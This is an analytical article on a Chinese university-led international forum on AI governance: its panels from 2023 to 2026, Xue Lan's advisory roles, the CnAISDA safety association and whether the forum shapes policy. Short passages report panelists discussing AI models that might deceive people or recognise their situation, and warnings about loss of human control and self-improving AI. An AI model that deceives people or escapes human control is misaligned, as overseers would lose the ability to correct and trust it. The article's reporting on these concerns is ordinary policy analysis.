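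- Zhou Bowen, a Tsinghua professor and former senior executive of the retailer JD.com, wanted governance to cover a model's whole life cycle. He included existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, among the reasons.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned that the most advanced models may be unsuitable for open release, because anyone could then use or alter them. He did not think that keeping models closed guaranteed safety either.

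In the discussion, the participants strongly agreed that developers should evaluate models for dangerous abilities, and that the existing tests were not good enough. Zhou predicted that aligning a model, meaning getting it to act on human values and intentions, would one day take more computing power than training it, and he wanted funding to shift accordingly. Some speakers thought that frontier AI favored attackers over defenders, so no single safeguard would be enough. One proposal was to create more national bodies like Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

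The second half focused on governments. Nicolas Miailhe of The Future Society, a think tank, suggested that countries agree on broad goals such as peace and prosperity before agreeing on strategies and standards. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai, argued that technical alignment can't replace outside auditing and other checks on companies. He also called the lack of a clear definition of artificial general intelligence an "emergency". Lee Wan Sie, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, described her country's work on testing.

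The panelists agreed that the world needs a common way to classify AI risks and plan responses, and that governments shouldn't ignore a frontier risk just because it is speculative. The second point goes further than the 2020 forum's consensus that some governance is necessary, because it rules out waiting for proof of harm. It doesn't settle how much a government should give up to guard against a harm that may never happen.

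Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said that geopolitical tension was leading countries to regulate AI too little, presumably because each fears slowing down its own companies. She and Chen Qi, a deputy director of CISS, wanted political discussion to shift from competition and export controls to common interests. The most important export controls at the time were American limits on selling advanced chips to China, so following this advice would have required more change from Washington than from Beijing.

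At the end, Concordia AI released a draft report in Chinese, "Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety", and asked experts for comments. HKUST's *Schedule* (2023) lists only Concordia AI, but I-AIIG, the governance center of the Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center were co-authors. The draft described possible practices for developers, along with Chinese and foreign policies. The report was unusually technical for a policy institute like I-AIIG.

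### Singapore and Melbourne

The Singapore forum added regulators and people who test AI systems. Tse again moderated the safety panel, where Xue spoke alongside the director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the chief technology officer of Britain's institute, Zhipu's chief scientist, and an EU official who joined by video. No one from the American or Chinese government was on the panel.

Chesterman had complained at the opening that talks on AI governance are usually too narrow, covering only the United States, Europe and China, and too shallow, stopping at principles. The conclusions that Koh and colleagues recorded only partly address his complaint. The safety panel did not agree on how much to invest in safety. It proposed global "red lines", levels of risk that no developer should cross, and discussed models that might deceive people or recognize their own situation. It hoped that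 2025 would bring a universally accepted definition of AI safety, a joint global safety project and systematic ways of handling chemical, biological and cyber risks.

Other panels were more practical. Specialists in testing said that fixed benchmarks go out of date as developers update their models, and called for automated tests that change with them. They also wanted a theory of why models fail, since safety research still relied on trial and error. A panel on quality assurance noted that a model can pass its developer's checks and still do harm once another company builds it into a product, and suggested using insurance prices to reward safer systems. When discussing international cooperation, the panelists favored regulating uses of AI rather than algorithms.

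In his keynote, Xue described a patchwork of overlapping bodies that lacks legitimacy, fairness and effectiveness. He wanted the UN to be the main place where governments consult, and proposed a fund to help developing countries with AI training and infrastructure.

The Melbourne forum, themed "Who Builds, Who Benefits?", moved away from frontier risks. Panels discussed what universities are for if machines can do knowledge work, who needs AI literacy, and how to adapt language models to cultures and languages with little training data. A public talk covered Indigenous languages. Stuart Russell gave a short address, and one of the seven panels covered AI safety and aimed to produce a shared map of the most pressing risks. Concordia AI, Anthropic and xAI are not on the agenda.

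I-AIIG also lists an outcome report for 2025. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* describes the results only vaguely, reporting that speakers discussed rules for high-risk systems, ways to connect different governance mechanisms, and the need for more dialogue.

### The 2026 meeting

The 2026 forum returned to HKUST for one day. It had two high-level dialogues and four thematic sessions, according to Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026), reprinted from the overseas edition of the People's Daily. The dialogues covered the new landscape of global AI governance and AI literacy and cognitive development. Their speakers came from mainland China, Singapore, Britain and international organizations.

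Law, education and the welfare of children were prominent. The ethics panel in Singapore had wanted children protected from addictive or manipulative AI, and education had been a theme in Melbourne. The host universities had much to say about education. Yang said that Tsinghua had helped universities across China build more than 70,000 courses that use AI. The NUS representative argued that universities must also teach students to think independently.

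The legal emphasis comes more from Hong Kong. HKUST had been developing an AI system for legal work, LexiHK, which Guo presented in 2024. This time Paul Lam, the city's secretary for justice, hosted what 谢 calls the first Hong Kong lecture on the rule of law and global AI governance. Harry Shum, HKUST's council chairman, said the question had changed from what AI can do to what it should do, and that general principles now had to become laws, clear responsibilities and working standards. Hong Kong's government is considering changes to its AI-related laws and has made a first review of more than 600 existing ones, according to the news outlet Jiemian's *港府:正考虑完善AI相关法律法规* (2026).

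## Where does the forum sit in Chinese AI policy circles?

Chinese officials often draw on professors' ideas when they write rules on AI, though professors can't issue rules themselves. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, some change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, engineers and companies then argue about solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and finally party and state bodies write the rules. A proposal can move back and forth between these layers several times. For example, academics and journalists documented how algorithms put food delivery workers in danger, and officials added protections for them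 to the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms.

The forum and its founder, the think tank I-AIIG, contribute ideas to Chinese AI policy. Sheehan praises I-AIIG's reports on what China can learn from other countries' rules for algorithms, and he lists Xue Lan and Liang Zheng among the notable scholars. He considers another think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), particularly influential. The industry ministry supervises CAICT, which also works closely with the main regulator, and this gives it an advantage over I-AIIG. Regulators also ask for ideas directly, as they did between 2017 and 2020, when they had policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government explore ways to regulate deepfakes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

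### Xue Lan's advisory posts

Xue chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which wrote the 2019 principles. The committee was set up to research policy recommendations and find areas for international cooperation. At least four of the seven members DigiChina names have spoken at the forum: Xue and Zeng Yi in 2020, and Gao Qiqi and Zhou Bowen in 2023.

The seventh of the 2019 principles calls for international dialogue and a "broad consensus" on a framework for governing AI, while respecting each country's own practices. Eighteen months later, Xue's institute opened a forum with much the same purpose.

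In September 2021 the committee published a longer set of ethical norms, which CSET, a Georgetown University research center, translated as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). The norms set out six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. They say people should be able to refuse an AI service, stop using it at any time and shut the system down, and they include the instruction "Ensure that AI is always under human control." They provide no means of enforcement and no penalties. According to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*, Xue said in June 2020 that more companies were adopting internal policies based on the earlier principles, though they needed to do more about privacy. Xue chaired the committee, so he was assessing its work from the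 inside.

It is unclear whether Xue still holds the post. A Tsinghua University biography (2022) calls him the chair, but a later Carnegie study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), uses the past tense. Tsinghua University's *Lan Xue* also lists him as a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Counsellors advise the government but have no vote on its regulations. SCAI's *Lan Xue* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, adds a seat on a national committee for strategic consultation. Xue can reach senior officials through posts like these without the forum, so it is hard to tell how much influence the forum itself has.

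### Xue's views in 2026

At the end of July 2026 the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a long interview with Xue, which the newsletter Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. Loss of control worried him most, and he said that both it and misuse had already begun to appear. He said humanity must keep ultimate control and avoid a stage where AI keeps improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could know how capable it would become. Asked whether a pause in development could work, he brought up this danger but neither backed nor rejected a pause. At the first forum he had put more weight on technology as a solution to governance problems.

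Much of the rest is close to official policy. Xue praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said no other country guides AI as actively as China. He saw "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present, although in June 2020 he had proposed that the two countries work together. He also said that China benefits from helping poorer countries adopt AI because its companies find new markets and applications developed abroad may be useful at home.

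Xue's concern about control is probably sincere. His interview in a party newspaper is weak evidence of that, but he has also expressed the concern in places where Beijing didn't set the terms. Singer and colleagues note that he signed two statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. He also warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems in an article he co-wrote for the journal Science.

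### The AI safety association

In February 2025 several of the forum's best-known speakers gained a more official platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others set up to study and test advanced models.

By 2024 those institutes were forming an international network without China. Sheehan writes in the 2026 essay *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. In June 2024 Max Tegmark, who had spoken at the first forum, raised the subject at a BAAI conference, and several Chinese panelists liked the idea. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, two other speakers from the 2020 forum, publicly argued for an institute that July, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's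 AI Safety Institute?*. Parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control it, and the government avoided choosing among them by settling on an association of existing institutions.

CnAISDA launched publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though the government may have approved the plan earlier. Zeng Yi showed a version of the name on a slide at the United Nations in September 2024, and a website was using the same Chinese name that month. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, says that CnAISDA was founded in June 2025. This can't be right, because DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described the association on 6 February, five days before its launch event. MIRI may have confused the founding date with the publication date of the Carnegie study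 it cites, which came out in June.

I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the association's launch. Singer and colleagues profile four people who helped build the association: Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying. All four spoke at the first forum. MIRI describes Yao, Xue and Zeng as the association's leadership, but DigiChina found no director, only a list of ten experts. Fu is not on the association's website, though she presented the association in Paris and in a newspaper article. The association's address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

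CnAISDA has little power of its own. Its eight member institutions include some that test AI models, such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had its own staff or budget. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* calls CnAISDA a loose network and suggests that the government had not yet decided how to approach AI safety. Companies renewed a set of safety commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was not among the signatories.

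Sheehan has heard that the association is under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency that has quietly coordinated AI policy among the ministries since ChatGPT appeared. If so, the forum's leading figures now have a link to one of the most powerful bodies in Chinese AI policy. Singer and colleagues, however, think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

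### Which ministries came

The 2020 agenda is the best evidence of the forum's access to government. I-AIIG lists four serving officials from Chinese ministries, two from the foreign ministry and one each from the ministries of science and industry. Three were heads or deputy heads of departments and one was a coordinator. Officials at this level know their subject but don't set national policy. I-AIIG's website links to the same three ministries.

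The agenda listed nobody from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that has written most of the country's binding rules on AI, including those on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. According to Sheehan, it drafts a regulation with help from outside experts, then brings in other ministries to sign the final version. Of the three ministries at the forum, only the industry ministry signed the first two of these regulations.

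The Cyberspace Administration's absence from the agenda is only limited evidence of the forum's standing in policy circles. An agenda doesn't show who declined an invitation or who sat in the audience. In December 2020 the agency had not yet published its first draft rules on algorithms, and it was a mainly domestic body with little experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials. Stronger evidence comes from a plan that the party's Central Committee published on 7 December 2020, eleven days before the forum opened. The plan called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which became the first two subjects of binding AI regulation in China, but no session of the forum was about either of them. The ministries' presence shows that I-AIIG could get officials to speak, but not that they used anything from the forum in their work.

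### Other places to discuss AI governance

The forum is one of several venues, and most of the others have closer ties to people in power.

| Venue | Convener | Main audience | Power to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum | Universities | Academics, companies, UN staff, some officials | None |
| WAIC and its high-level meeting | Chinese government | National leaders, officials, companies, researchers | The chair issues a statement; China announces its own policies |
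| WAICO | Member governments | Governments | Members can agree on joint action |
| World Internet Conference | Cyberspace Administration | Officials, companies, academics | None, but the host writes AI rules |
| Closed track two talks | Think tanks and universities | Small groups of experts and former officials | None, but participants can brief governments |

WAIC has a higher political profile than the forum. Xi gave the keynote in Shanghai in July 2026, and the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general attended. People came from more than 100 countries and international organizations, according to the chair's statement in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

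China used the occasion to launch the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with 29 founding members. Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026) also reports an offer of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. Xue denies that WAICO is meant to replace the UN. He says the UN has legitimacy because nearly every country belongs to it, while WAICO can turn ideas into action.

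The Cyberspace Administration has little need of a university's conference because it has other international venues for AI. It has its own, the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which also publishes reports on AI. One of these reports, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, includes contributors from Tsinghua, Chinese companies and two German universities. The regulator also hosted a session on AI cooperation at the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum in Norway, according to Digital Watch's *Global consensus grows on inclusive and cooperative AI governance at IGF 2025* (2025).

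Speakers at the forum know that anyone can listen. By contrast, participants in track two talks, such as the CISS project with Brookings, can try out ideas that they would not defend in public, but outsiders can't check what anyone said.

Besides the forum, I-AIIG has held its own session at WAIC every year since 2023. The 2025 speakers included Li Meng, a former vice minister of science, and Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, according to I-AIIG's *Forum on “Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In 2026 Alexander De Croo, the head of UNDP, gave the keynote. UNDP has mostly sent staff from its China office to the December forum, so WAIC seems to attract more senior guests. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) calls the 2026 session the institute's largest at WAIC so far, with over 300 people present and 150,000 online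 views. That is odd, because the institute had reported more than 500 registrations and nearly half a million viewers the year before.

### I-AIIG and the United Nations

In April 2026 the United Nations University and Tsinghua announced a joint center at I-AIIG, the UNU Hub on Promoting Ethical and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development. Liang Zheng coordinates it with Jaimee Stuart of the UN university's Macau institute. They plan joint research on AI risks, training for policymakers and a dual master's degree (United Nations University, 2026). The two signatories, Tshilidzi Marwala and Yang Bin, had attended the forum regularly since 2023. The forum probably helped the partnership, though neither university says so.

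On 6 July 2026, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute, a think tank, held an official side event at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Dialogue drew over 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Nearly 200 people took part in the side event, including China's deputy representative to the UN in Geneva and Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

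Xue proposed "safe zones" there, meaning subjects such as AI safety on which scientists could keep working together despite political tension. He objected to excluding researchers because of their nationality and asked national AI safety bodies to cooperate more closely (I-AIIG, 2026). China's safety body would benefit from this cooperation because it began outside the international network.

### Two readings of the forum

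In a 2023 post about a session it had chaired at the forum, Concordia AI called the event "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China." Its role there gave it a reason to rate the event highly. The claim also covers only governance-focused conferences, which leaves out WAIC, a far bigger event.

The forum is arguably a good place to hear Chinese thinking. Singer and colleagues write that academics are often the main channel for policy ideas in China and that many advise senior leaders. Sheehan finds the debate on AI rules unusually lively and open, perhaps because the questions are technical and ministries have not had decades to build up entrenched interests. A foreigner who listens to Xue or Zeng may therefore get an early idea of what advisers will tell officials.

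Singer and colleagues argue that foreign ideas about AI safety can spread in China without a treaty, once Chinese institutions adapt them. Their main example is a pledge that AI developers made in Seoul in May 2024 to write safety frameworks with set risk thresholds. Seventeen Chinese companies later signed a domestic version. Anthropic had explained a framework of this kind at the forum five months before the Seoul pledge, so some Chinese researchers had already heard the idea.

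The argument that the forum mainly carries official positions abroad starts with its founder, I-AIIG, which says it wants to support China's part in global AI governance. Singer and colleagues write that university presidents in China are generally party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. Few scholars will contradict Xi in public. Sheehan also sees a general problem for foreigners, which is that the Chinese best placed to talk to Americans often have no real power, while those with power have little experience of such talks or interest in them.

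He adds that the goal of becoming a world leader in AI governance is only a "nice-to-have" for China and did little to drive its regulations. A conference about international governance therefore has little direct connection to the drafting of those rules.

Some speeches don't fit this second reading. A UN official warned the first forum about the use of AI surveillance for political suppression, and HKUST's provost described the conflict between Beijing's standards and Hong Kong's autonomy. But the government risks little by tolerating such remarks at a meeting that decides nothing. The forum is useful for learning how Chinese advisers think, but there is no good evidence that it changes what the government does.

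### Have any of its proposals become policy?

Sheehan looks for influence by taking a finished regulation and tracing its terms back to whoever used them first. Tencent, for instance, popularized "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and the term ended up in the 2022 regulation. Neither Sheehan nor Singer and colleagues trace a rule to a session of the forum, and the Carnegie study covers I-AIIG's conferences in one sentence.

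Several proposals resemble later events. In 2020 Fu proposed an international committee on AI governance, and a year later Xue proposed something similar within the UN. In October 2023 China's foreign ministry supported discussions on an international AI institution under the UN, and by July 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue. But many people outside China had made such proposals too, and UN member states created the Dialogue through their own agreement, the Global Digital Compact. WAICO is even less like Fu's committee, because its early projects are mostly about training and access to AI.

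Participants at the 2023 forum also suggested that more countries set up bodies like Britain's AI Safety Institute, and China did so 14 months later. Sheehan attributes the move to China's wish to join the international network of such bodies, which is a simpler explanation than the forum's influence.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the committee that Xue chaired than for the forum. Sheehan writes that the committee's principles affected the wording of later documents, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. In July 2026 Xi called for measures to "ensure that AI is always under human control", which in translation matches the 2021 norms word for word. But the committee may have taken some of its language from Xi. In a 2018 speech he said that China must make AI safe, reliable and controllable, and the committee used the same three adjectives in its principles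 the next year. The similarity between Xi's later language and the committee's therefore does not necessarily show that the committee changed his views.

In June 2020, Xue called for the United States and China to work together on AI. In May 2026, after a summit between Xi and Donald Trump, the two governments agreed to start official talks on AI. Sheehan names Liao Min, a vice minister of finance, as the Chinese official reportedly involved in the preparations. The finance ministry had no speaker at the first forum.
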